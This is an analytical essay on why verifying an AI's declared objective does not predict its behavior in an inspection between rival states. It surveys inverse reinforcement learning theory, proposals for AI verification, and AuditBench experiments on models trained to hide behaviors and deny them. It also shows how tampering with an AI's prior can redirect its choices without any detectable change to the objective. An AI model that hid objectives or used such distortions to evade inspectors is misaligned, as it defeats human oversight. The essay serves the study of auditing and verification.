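# Why knowing an AI's objective does not tell you what it will do when its beliefs and planner are unverified

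## What is an inspector told when an AI's objective is declared?

To act on a goal, an artificial intelligence (AI) system also needs beliefs about the world and a way to choose actions based on the goal and those beliefs. Decision theory, a field spanning philosophy and economics that studies rational choice, treats these three things separately. The distinction matters in practice when two states distrust each other's AI. One may offer to declare its system's objective and let the other confirm it. The second state would then know one of the things the system's behavior depends on, and would have to judge how well it could predict that behavior from the objective alone.

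### Objective, beliefs and planner

An AI's *objective* is the function for scoring outcomes that its builders want it to maximise. Decision theorists call it utility. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, call it reward. The *owner* builds and runs the AI, and the *inspector* is a rival party that checks it. A *declared objective* is one that the owner has stated and the inspector has confirmed is in the system.

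An AI's *beliefs* consist of a prior and a world model; the word implies nothing about an inner life. The *prior* is the probabilities the AI assigns to states of the world before it sees new evidence. The *world model* is its account of which states are possible and what each action leads to in each of them. The *planner* is the procedure that turns an objective and beliefs into actions. It determines which plans the AI considers, how far ahead it looks, and how it compares them. The result is a *policy*, the rule that determines what the AI does in every situation.

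policy = planner(objective, beliefs)

In the textbook case the planner goes through every available action, works out its expected value (EV) and picks the action with the highest:

EV(action) = sum over all states of: probability of the state × score of the outcome that the action has in that state

The prior supplies the probabilities, the world model supplies the outcomes, and the objective supplies only the scores. An inspector who has verified the objective therefore knows how the AI would score any outcome, but still has to find out which outcomes it expects, how likely it thinks they are, and whether it compares all the actions in this way.

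### The water reserve

Two countries, A and B, share one water reserve. Country A runs an AI that allocates the water, and country B inspects the AI. Its declared objective is to maximise the number of people supplied, in thousands, counting both countries equally. A drought will strike one of the countries, and the AI must commit the water before anyone knows which. The true probability is 0.3 that the drought strikes A and 0.7 that it strikes B. The AI can send the reserve to A, send it to B, split it, or withhold it.

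| Action | Drought in A (0.3) | Drought in B (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to A | 100 | 20 | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 |
| Send to B | 20 | 100 | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76 |
| Split | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Withhold | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An AI with honest beliefs and an honest planner sends the reserve to B, which supplies 76,000 people on average. Splitting the reserve guarantees supplies for 70,000 whichever country the drought strikes, but the objective counts only the number of people supplied, so the guarantee adds nothing and sending the reserve to B scores higher. A *strictly dominated action* is one that some other action, or a random mix of actions, beats in every state of the world. Withholding is strictly dominated by each of the other three actions.

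B's inspector learns from the declaration that the system counts a person in B for as much as a person in A, which usefully rules out an AI built to look after A's citizens first. But almost nothing in the table comes from the objective. The world model contains the claim that the reserve supplies 100,000 people when it goes to the stricken country and 20,000 when it goes to the other, which depends on pipes, populations and rainfall. The 0.3 and 0.7 are the prior. B's own hydrologists may have good estimates of all these figures, and B can use them to calculate what an honest AI *ought* to do. But the declaration does not establish whether A's AI works with the same figures. Watching the AI at work does not settle this either, because many different pairings of objective and planner produce the same behavior.

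### Why a rival would ask for the objective

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* recounts that early discussions of AI safety often assumed advanced systems would have elegant architectures, transparent to other systems of similar intelligence. Such systems could check each other's source code. If they also held their goals in a compact form, such as a utility function, they could form alliances by merging those functions. An inspector with the full source code of such a simple system would presumably learn its beliefs and planner as well as its objective, which is more than a declaration of the objective alone provides.

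Fear gives states a more immediate motive. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the risk that if the United States seemed about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten other nations' survival, its adversaries might start a preventive war, even if the danger were imaginary. The United States could lower that risk by credibly committing to restraint, but Patell and Guest see two obstacles. Promises that bind a country today may not constrain it much once AI has made it far stronger. A country's intentions also change as officials are replaced or change their minds.

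An objective inside a machine seems to avoid the second obstacle, because it does not change with an election and a returning inspector might notice if someone rewrote it. One of Patell and Guest's measures is to write sovereignty into model specs, the documents in which developers set down how their models should behave.

*Treaty-Following AI* makes the proposal that comes closest to inspecting objectives. States would deploy AI agents that follow instructions loyally but refuse any goal or action that would breach a designated treaty. Such agents might need less monitoring, which could otherwise expose sensitive information about how a state directs them. The paper makes the proposal conditional on overcoming technical, legal and political hurdles. In the water reserve example, suppose a treaty forbids A to leave B short of water in a drought. An agent that sincerely refuses to breach the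 treaty will still send the water to A if it mistakenly expects the drought there, because it refuses only the harm it foresees.

### What published proposals would check

Governments are a long way from inspections of this kind. After their summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to continue talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for dangerous incidents. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected this to lead to incident notices but not to comprehensive governance. Researchers' proposals go much further, and most start with the hardware.

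The model for inspecting AI is arms control, where inspectors check things they can see and count. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on that history and on data from 33 treaties. It proposes continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud use, with on-site inspections as the second layer. The paper also concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because a chemical weapons inspector checks whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

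*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposed agreements into 34 categories. On-site inspectors appear in seven of the eight. Other categories include tamper-proof cameras, kill-switches, chip location registries, satellite surveillance and whistleblower protection. Several measures aim to establish what the chips have been doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the verifier records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data center, and the owner must later show that the declared workloads match the record. If they match, the verifier learns that no undeclared computation took place, but learns nothing about what the declared model predicts about the world.

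Other checks concern the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check that the model a rival evaluates is the one the owner deploys. Evaluation would take place in a secure enclave on the chip, which runs only code both sides have approved, and the inspector would confirm that the model's code and weights (the numbers a network acquires in training) match those in use. This would catch an owner who substitutes a weaker model for the test. For limits on AI research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms, including AI-assisted code review, resident auditors and chips that run only approved models.

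How much of this would work is uncertain. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-center computation but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons.

None of these lists contains a check on an AI's beliefs. Koopmanschap and Barten's 34 categories and Scher's 28 mechanisms come from papers about limits on hardware or research, where such a check would be unlikely to appear. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest scope. Its methods apply to any rule that negotiators can state in terms of measurable properties of models, data and code, so they would cover a rule about beliefs if anyone could say how to measure them. Its closest examples are a test of a model's dangerous "propensities"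 and a norm of truthfulness, which developers would promote through training data and input filters. But requiring a system to be truthful to its users is not the same as checking the probabilities it acts on. A's AI could answer every question about the reserve truthfully, as far as its information goes, and still have the wrong odds of a drought.

Objectives fare only slightly better. Scher and Thiergart discuss designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for the systems of their day after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for later ones. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls today's model specs "far from reliable" in its *Summary* of their work. Part of the trouble is the kind of evidence available. Arms inspectors rely on physical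 measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards. But no method for examining the inside of a neural network yet gives conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

### Granting that the inspector has read the objective correctly

Even so, we will assume that B's inspector has succeeded. The objective in A's system is the head count that A declared, B knows this for certain, and nobody has tampered with it since. We make this assumption because it favors the inspector. If A's system can surprise B even then, there is more room for surprise when the objective is in doubt.

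For neural networks, it is very generous to assume that an inspector can be told the objective. The programmer of a classical planning system writes the objective in a particular line of code, which an inspector can read. A neural network has no such line, and whatever aims it has are spread across billions of weights, mixed up with everything else it has learned. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports components inside a language model that encode the next sub-goal of a programming task, such as merging two halves of a list, separately from the code that will carry it out. A probe can turn the encoding into a description in plain English. This is progress, but knowing a sub-goal a few steps ahead tells an inspector much less than knowing the function by which a system ranks all outcomes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026)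 finds that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents.

The best figures on what an auditor can find come from experiments in which researchers plant something in a model and have others look for it. Marks and colleagues planted a concealed objective in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expanded the exercise to 56 models. These were versions of one open language model, each trained to show one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some learned the behavior from sample conversations and others from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

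The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised that to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read or alter the network's internal activity did worse than the best tool, and one meant to steer the target toward honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. A technique from Marks and colleagues, in which the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, made no difference by itself, but the success rate reached 53.2% when a second model supplied varied prompts for it.

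These numbers could understate or overstate what a real inspection would find. The investigator was a small model on a short budget, and a state's inspectorate would bring far more to the task. But ten guesses is a lenient standard, and several of the planted behaviors show up in everyday replies, where a carefully hidden objective might not. B should worry most about how much the results depended on the target's training, because in an inspection between rivals the owner chooses how to train the system. The best tool found the behavior in more than 80% of runs when the target had learned it from documents. When the target had learned it from sample conversations, the tool's advantage largely disappeared after the stricter form of training against confession.

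## Can an AI's objective be worked out from its behavior?

If questioning a system does not reveal its objective, an inspector can try to infer the objective from the system's behavior. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and produces behavior. To find a reward that would explain the behavior, the inspector has to assume something about how the system turns rewards into actions. The usual assumption is that the system picks the best action available, perhaps with some random errors.

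Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences from its behavior without assuming that the agent is rational. Their concern was with people, who depart from rationality in systematic ways, but their central theorem holds for any agent.

### Any objective can explain any behavior

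Their setting is generous to the observer, who knows the environment completely: the possible states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The observer also knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states it has never reached. Further watching would add nothing. The remaining task is to split the policy π into a reward function R, which gives each pair of state and action a score between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is a *decomposition* of the policy if

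p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" to mean everything between an agent's objective and its behavior, including its beliefs. Under this definition, a false belief is a fault in the planner even if the agent reasons flawlessly from it. We will call a planner in this sense a *broad planner*, and use "planner" for the narrower sense, which leaves beliefs out.

Their Theorem 1 has two halves. The first is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some broad planner turns R into π. The proof is to choose the planner p that ignores its input and always returns π, so that p(R) = π for every R. The second is that for every broad planner and every policy it can produce, some reward function makes it produce that policy. This follows from what it means for a planner to be able to produce a policy.

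So even perfect knowledge of the behavior rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. They also borrow a bound on *regret*, the reward a policy misses compared with the best possible policy. Whatever policy an observer adopts to serve the agent's unknown wishes, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

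### Five explanations for one delivery

Suppose A's AI sends the reserve to B, as an honest AI would. The table gives five decompositions of that choice, with the score that each objective assigns to each action. (Dividing the head counts to bring them between −1 and 1 would change nothing.)

| Broad planner | Send to A | Send to B | Split | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: take the highest expected score | 44 | 76 | 70 | 10 |
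| Indifferent: send to B whatever the scores are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: take the highest immediate score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: take the lowest immediate score | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign-flipped: take the lowest expected score | −44 | −76 | −70 | −10 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle rows degenerate because in each of them either the planner or the reward contains the entire policy. The indifferent planner contains the policy, and its reward is zero everywhere. The greedy planner is trivial, and its reward contains the policy, since it is 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both signs reversed. These pairs also lead to implausible conclusions about the agent's competence. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, the agent never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair, it makes the worst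 possible mistake at every step.

The last row reverses the signs of both the objective and the planner in the honest explanation. The objective now counts every person supplied as a loss, and the planner picks the option that scores lowest, so the water still goes to B.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right one

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the most general version they knew, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. This length is called Kolmogorov complexity.

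In any decomposition, applying the planner to the reward gives back the policy. One short extra instruction therefore turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few short instructions also turn the policy into each of the three degenerate pairs, so none of those can be much more complex than the policy. The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore within some constant c of that of the simplest decomposition. A short program can also put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, so the sign-flipped pair is within c of the original, and simplicity cannot be used to distinguish an objective from its exact opposite.

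These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one in which the conversions add at most c to the program's length. They concede that unreasonable languages exist. For example, one could design a language in which the true pair is the single character "0" and every rival is very long. Which languages count as reasonable is an old open problem.

The argument also depends on a conjecture by Armstrong and Mindermann that the pair of planner and objective people would accept as sensible is well above the minimum complexity, so a search for the simplest pair would miss it. The sensible pair is the one that matches human judgements about which actions are mistakes. It has to include the size of each human bias in each situation. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for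 goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals, and in one person over time. After centuries of study, nobody has found a simple way to derive a sensible decomposition from behavior.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length leaves the indifferent pair as simple as before. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or the reward alone, does not help, because every degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one can build new pairs that split the policy between planner and reward in any proportion.

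Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add *normative assumptions* about which objectives are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which cannot be learned from observation alone. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

### Does the complexity argument hold?

Two pairs of "comparable" complexity can be very far apart in probability, depending on the constant c. Simplicity priors commonly halve the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program, so a gap of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. A peer reviewer for NIPS (2018), where Armstrong and Mindermann submitted the paper, objected that if the constant is large, "among the simplest pairs" includes exponentially many pairs, and that the version under review gave no upper limit for the constant. The same reviewer at first called the assumption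 that the sensible pair is complex unjustified, but then found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing and raised the score.

This criticism applies less to the sign-flipped pair, because which version needs the extra minus signs depends on convention. An engineer used to minimising a cost function would write the flipped version first.

A more fundamental objection is that the shortest program for the policy might itself be the sensible planner applied to the sensible objective. Every degenerate pair would then contain that program plus some extra code, so a search that starts with the shortest programs would reach the sensible pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann's supporting arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but their conclusion requires it to be more complex than the policy, which may also be very complex.

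One reply to the objection is that the sensible pair determines both the policy and how large the agent's mistake is in every situation. A program that produces two complicated things is normally longer than a program that produces one, unless there is a short method for computing the mistakes from the policy. Nobody has found such a method, but the objection amounts to the claim that one exists, so the reply comes close to assuming what it has to prove.

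The second part of the objection is that similar reasoning would seem to show that physicists cannot separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe, because degenerate combinations of the two would be equally simple. I find this part weaker. Physicists want to predict what happens, including in experiments nobody has run. The equivalent for an agent is finding its policy, which already covers states the agent never reaches. Splitting that policy into aims and competence is an additional step.

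The conjecture is probably more plausible for some agents than for others. It looks likely for a human brain, since nothing suggests that evolution built a reward function and a planner as separate parts. For an AI built as a planning program with a separate objective, the objection is strong, because the AI really does produce its behavior by applying the planner to the objective. Neural networks could fall anywhere between these two cases. Both arguments apply Occam's razor to the agent's complete policy, which no actual inspector will have.

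Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the agent. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. These objectives are opposites, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, an inspector could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the variable labeled as her chance of winning really holds that quantity. The same problem arises for an inspector who finds a number labeled as the probability of drought in A's system.

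### The inspector has the opposite problem

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer is trying to infer an unknown objective, whereas B's inspector already knows the objective but not the AI's beliefs or planner. The first half of Theorem 1 applies to this case too. If R is fixed at the head count, for every policy there is still a broad planner that produces it from R. A's AI could therefore have the declared objective and still send the water to A, send it to B, split it or withhold it. It would withhold the water, for example, if its planner chose the action with the lowest expected score. If the AI receives one of ten different forecasts before it acts and has four actions to choose from, it has 4¹⁰ possible policies, or about a million, and the confirmed objective by itself excludes none of them.

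Behavior does narrow this down. If the AI sends the reserve to A, B knows that something between objective and action differs from the honest case, but not what. The AI may compare the actions correctly but wrongly expect a drought in A, or it may have the right odds but a planner that stops before considering every action. A broad planner includes both faults, but the distinction matters to B because better rainfall data would correct only the first.

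The two problems also differ in purpose. Armstrong's essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes describing an agent to predict it from describing it to learn what it wants and satisfy that. An inspector mainly wants to predict. If B had the AI's complete policy, it could look up what the AI would do in any drought and would have little need for the objective. But B has only a record of past allocations, and it needs the objective to infer from that record what the AI would do in new situations.

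The theorem is mathematically trivial. The paper labels the proof trivial, and the NIPS reviewer thought that this part added little to earlier work and that the real contribution was the result on simplicity. Nobody builds a planner that minimises its own objective by accident, so B could reasonably set such planners aside and assume that A's AI is competent, meaning that it chooses the action it rates best. The question is then how much B gains from that assumption.

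### What competence buys

For an observer who is looking for the objective, it buys a great deal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give to the theorem, a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

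(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy. The inequality means that the agent never gains by taking some other action for one step. Each observation therefore rules out some reward functions, whereas under Theorem 1 the observer could rule out none.

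Many reward functions usually fit the observed behavior, and Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into two kinds. Some of it is *representational*. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, changes no decision in any environment, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward function that is constant everywhere also fits any behavior, because it makes every action equally good. The rest of the ambiguity is *experimental*, which means that the same behavior may happen to be optimal for two different objectives in the environment where the observer watched.

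Observing the agent in more environments can remove the experimental part of the ambiguity. An observer who can put the agent into any environment that shares a fixed set of states and actions can recover its reward function to any desired precision, though the representational ambiguity remains. The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. Amin and Singh give the example of a psychologist who rearranges a maze to find out what a mouse wants. Similarly, B could ask to run A's AI on a series of simulated reservoirs.

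Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirm in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward. They resolve the ambiguity for agents that randomize their actions in a way known as entropy regularization. An agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action ranks first, but if its chance of choosing an action depends on that action's value in a known way, how often it chooses the other actions gives information about their values.

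Armstrong and Mindermann present their own result as a third kind of ambiguity, which appears when the agent may be suboptimal. Extra environments do not remove it, because an indifferent planner can match the agent's behavior in all of them. All the gains described so far depend on knowing how the agent plans and on the agent being right about its environment.

### A known objective, a competent planner and new conditions

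B's position is closest to the one Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) analyze in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their observer knows the AI's objective because it can see how well each outcome scores. The AI always takes the action with the highest expected score under its own world model. They even assume that this model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where the observer has been watching. The model can be wrong only about conditions that have not occurred there.

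In their example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Its objective is the highest average health score, where each patient scores 0 or 1. Forty percent of patients have good blood pressure. All of them do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. Over all patients, treatment 1 averages 0.6 and treatment 0 averages 0.4. The hospital then gives the AI a new group of patients, who also take a drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

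The records show that patients who would have had good blood pressure anyway contribute 0.4 to the average under treatment 1 and 0.2 under treatment 0. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent fare when a drug corrects their blood pressure, so they could add anything from 0 to 0.6. In the AI's world model, the expected score could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0 for treatment 1 and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. These ranges overlap, and Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit every observation equally well but favor different treatments. The first predicts 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, so an AI with that model chooses treatment 1. The second predicts 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0, so an AI with that model chooses treatment 0.

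Their theorem generalizes the example. An observer can rule out an action under the new conditions if and only if, given the records, its best case is worse than some other action's worst case. The range between each action's worst and best cases shrinks as the new conditions become more common in the old data. If A and B built a canal that kept the river full all year, B could predict the AI fairly well if the river had usually been full before, but hardly at all if it had usually been low.

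Bellot and colleagues also prove that behavior alone cannot establish whether an AI's world model represents its decisions as fair or harmful. One of their examples is an AI that allocates resources. An observer could watch every allocation it makes without learning whether its world model represents them as fair.

B is still better off than under Theorem 1, where it could rule out nothing. With competence and grounding, B can sometimes rule out an action, and sometimes all but one. The remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the AI's beliefs about untested conditions. If B could also confirm that the world model is right about the new canal, B could calculate the AI's choice in advance.

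### Assuming the wrong dynamics or the wrong discount rate

B may also make mistaken assumptions about the AI. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which mistaken assumptions still lead an observer to the right reward function. Under their weaker standard, the inferred reward is right if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and under their stricter one, it must rank all policies in the same order.

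The assumption that the agent is perfectly optimal is not robust to any misspecification, even by the weaker standard. A common alternative is to assume "Boltzmann rationality", where the agent takes better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. By the weaker standard, this gives the right answer for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often. By the stricter standard, it is robust only to a mistake about how noisy the agent is. The third standard model, in which the agent maximises a mix of reward and randomness, is likewise robust only to a mistake about the weight on randomness.

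None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the environment's dynamics (what each action leads to) or the discount factor. Skalse and Abate extend this result to any model in which behavior stays the same when the reward changes in ways that don't affect the ranking of policies. This should cover most natural models.

Some changes to a reward function preserve the ranking of policies only for a particular discount factor or particular dynamics. For example, if Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, we can add γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each step. When the agent discounts by γ, these additions cancel over a long run, except for a term that depends only on where the agent started, so every policy keeps its rank. With a different discount factor, something is left over at each step, and the ranking can change. Mistakes about dynamics have a similar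 effect. We can move reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same, but the average stays the same only for one set of probabilities.

The water reserve shows how this could mislead B. Suppose A's AI can release water this year to supply 60,000 people or store it and supply 100,000 next year. If its discount factor is 0.5, next year's 100,000 count as 50,000, and it releases the water now. B's analysts assume a discount factor of 0.9, which would make storage worth 90,000. If they were trying to infer the objective, they would conclude that the objective gives a person supplied this year at least one and a half times the weight of a person supplied next year, and that A's declaration was false. Since they know the declaration is true, they look for the fault in the AI's beliefs instead. They conclude that it expects stored water to supply fewer than 67,000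 people, perhaps because it overestimates evaporation, although its beliefs about evaporation are accurate.

Skalse and Abate's result concerns only *exact* agreement about optimal policies or rankings. If the assumed discount factor is close to the true one, they expect the inferred reward to be close as well, but they leave the proof to later work. Restricting the possible rewards can also remove the problem. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

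Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argues that no realistic model of human behavior will be entirely free of such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It also cites experiments by other researchers in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models led to smaller ones. An AI may be easier to model than a person, because its owner can disclose the AI's discount factor and the dynamics it assumes. But then B is relying on the owner's unverified statement about the planner and the world model.

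### Can anyone attribute goals from behavior at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can objectively measure whether a system pursues a goal. They mainly target a measure that treats a system as directed toward a goal to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that goal helps predict its actions. The standard example is a mouse that keeps moving toward cheese.

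They show that the measure can fail when the mouse has a goal it cannot achieve. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering. They also ask how specifically to describe a goal, since the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry. Finally, they add a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, the computation required by known methods grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

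I think these examples support a weaker conclusion than the paper's. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that one can measure a system's abilities first and then ask whether it uses them, which could handle many of the cases where the system lacks an ability. Goals that differ only in detail are a case of Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity, and an experimenter can tell many of them apart by changing the maze. A quantity can also have a definite value even if it is impractical to compute.

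The problem of fine detail affects B even with a confirmed objective. "People supplied" could mean people with any running water or people with enough to drink, either for a day or for the whole drought. The formula in the system determines how the AI scores a number, but which events add to that number depends on its world model.

The assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. A biologist watching an animal can safely guess that it wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can then work out what it believes. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, which leaves the interpretation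 of its behavior "very underdetermined".

If B confirmed the objective, B would be in roughly the biologist's position, knowing the goal but still having to work out the beliefs. The same paper explains why that can still be hard. A language model is easy to catch in a contradiction, but if it only talks, it is not obvious what evidence would show which statement reflects its true belief. Systems that act in the world provide more evidence, because their actions may contradict what they say. A's AI acts in the world, so each allocation it makes gives B some evidence of where it expected the drought.

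## How far can beliefs alone change what an AI does?

Suppose country A wants the water for itself, but B's inspector has confirmed that the AI's objective counts people in both countries equally. A cannot change the objective without being caught, but it can still choose the AI's starting probabilities, because nobody has checked those. In this section, A has not tampered with the planner, and only the AI's beliefs are wrong.

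### Trading probability for weight

The true probability of a drought in A is 0.3. If A sets the AI's prior to 0.7 instead, the AI values a shipment to A at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 and a shipment to B at 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44. It sends the reserve to A and expects to supply 76,000 people. At the true probability, that shipment supplies 44,000 people on average, 32,000 fewer than an honest AI would supply.

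A smaller distortion in the AI's beliefs would be enough to change its choice. Let q be the probability the AI assigns to a drought in A. Sending the reserve to A is worth 20 + 80q, sending it to B is worth 100 − 80q, and splitting it is worth 70 whatever q is.

| Believed probability of drought in A | What the AI does | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | Send to B | 76 |
| 0.375 to 0.625 | Split | 70 |
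| Above 0.625 | Send to A | 44 |

B loses the full shipment if the prior is 0.38, but nothing changes if it is 0.36. A competent hydrologist could easily be wrong by that much.

A short piece of algebra shows what the false prior amounts to. Write p(s) for the true probability of a state s, q(s) for the probability the AI gives it, and u(a, s) for the score of action a in that state. The AI ranks actions by the sum of q(s) × u(a, s) over all states. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(s) leaves the sum unchanged:

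sum of q(s) × u(a, s) = sum of p(s) × [q(s)/p(s)] × u(a, s)

The right-hand side is the expected value that an agent with the true prior p would calculate if its utility in each state were multiplied by q(s)/p(s). The two sides are equal for every action, so the two agents make the same choices. This *exchange rule* holds for any number of states and actions, as long as p(s) is above zero wherever q(s) is.

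In the reserve example, the multiplier is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, if the drought strikes A, and 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, if it strikes B. The first is 5.4 times the second, so the AI with the false prior behaves like an AI with accurate odds that gives a person supplied during a drought in A 5.4 times the weight of one supplied during a drought in B. B would have immediately rejected an objective with those weights, but the objective it verified counts everyone equally.

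The extra weight applies to the scenario in which drought strikes A, not to A's citizens specifically. If A is stricken and the water goes to B, the 20,000 people it supplies there also count 5.4 times. The weighting still mostly helps A's people, because the reserve does most of its good in the stricken country, but it is not the same as a bias by nationality. If the objective openly favored A's citizens, weighting them only a little over 1.7 times as heavily would be enough for a shipment to A to beat a shipment to B.

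### An old problem in decision theory

Decision theorists came across the exchange rule while trying to work out people's beliefs from their choices. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of modern probability theory, held that the bets a person would accept reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory seemed to prove him right. If someone's choices obey Savage's axioms, we can describe that person as maximising expected utility, and only one set of probabilities appears to fit.

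That uniqueness depends on the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world, as Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. The axioms do not guarantee this, and no choice between bets could show it to be false. Without the assumption, the exchange rule converts any prior that gives every state some chance into any other such prior without changing the agent's choices. An observer could therefore always describe the agent as thinking all the states equally likely.

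People's utility often depends on the state of the world. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, mention someone who prefers to carry an umbrella if it rains and not to carry one if the sun shines. Their main example is life insurance, where a person may accept financial risks more readily if they live than if they die. They argue that in such cases there is no obvious way to tell which of the many possible sets of probabilities represents the person's beliefs.

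Baccelli retells an example from a 1990 paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in which two analysts describe every bet correctly but infer different probabilities because they count in different currencies, here called dollars and euros. A dollar will be worth one euro if a certain event happens and half a euro if it does not. A bettor is indifferent between winning a dollar if the event happens and winning a dollar if it does not. The analyst who counts in dollars concludes that the bettor thinks the event has a probability of one half. The analyst who counts in euros sees someone indifferent between one euro if the event happens and half a euro if it does not, and concludes that the bettor thinks the probability is one third.

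By verifying the objective, B learns that the AI gives a person supplied the same score in either drought. If the AI also uses the payoffs in the table, B can infer from a shipment to A that the AI put the chance of a drought there at 0.625 or more. Methods for eliciting beliefs build on this kind of inference. But B can make the inference only after seeing the AI choose, and verifying the objective does not prevent the choice.

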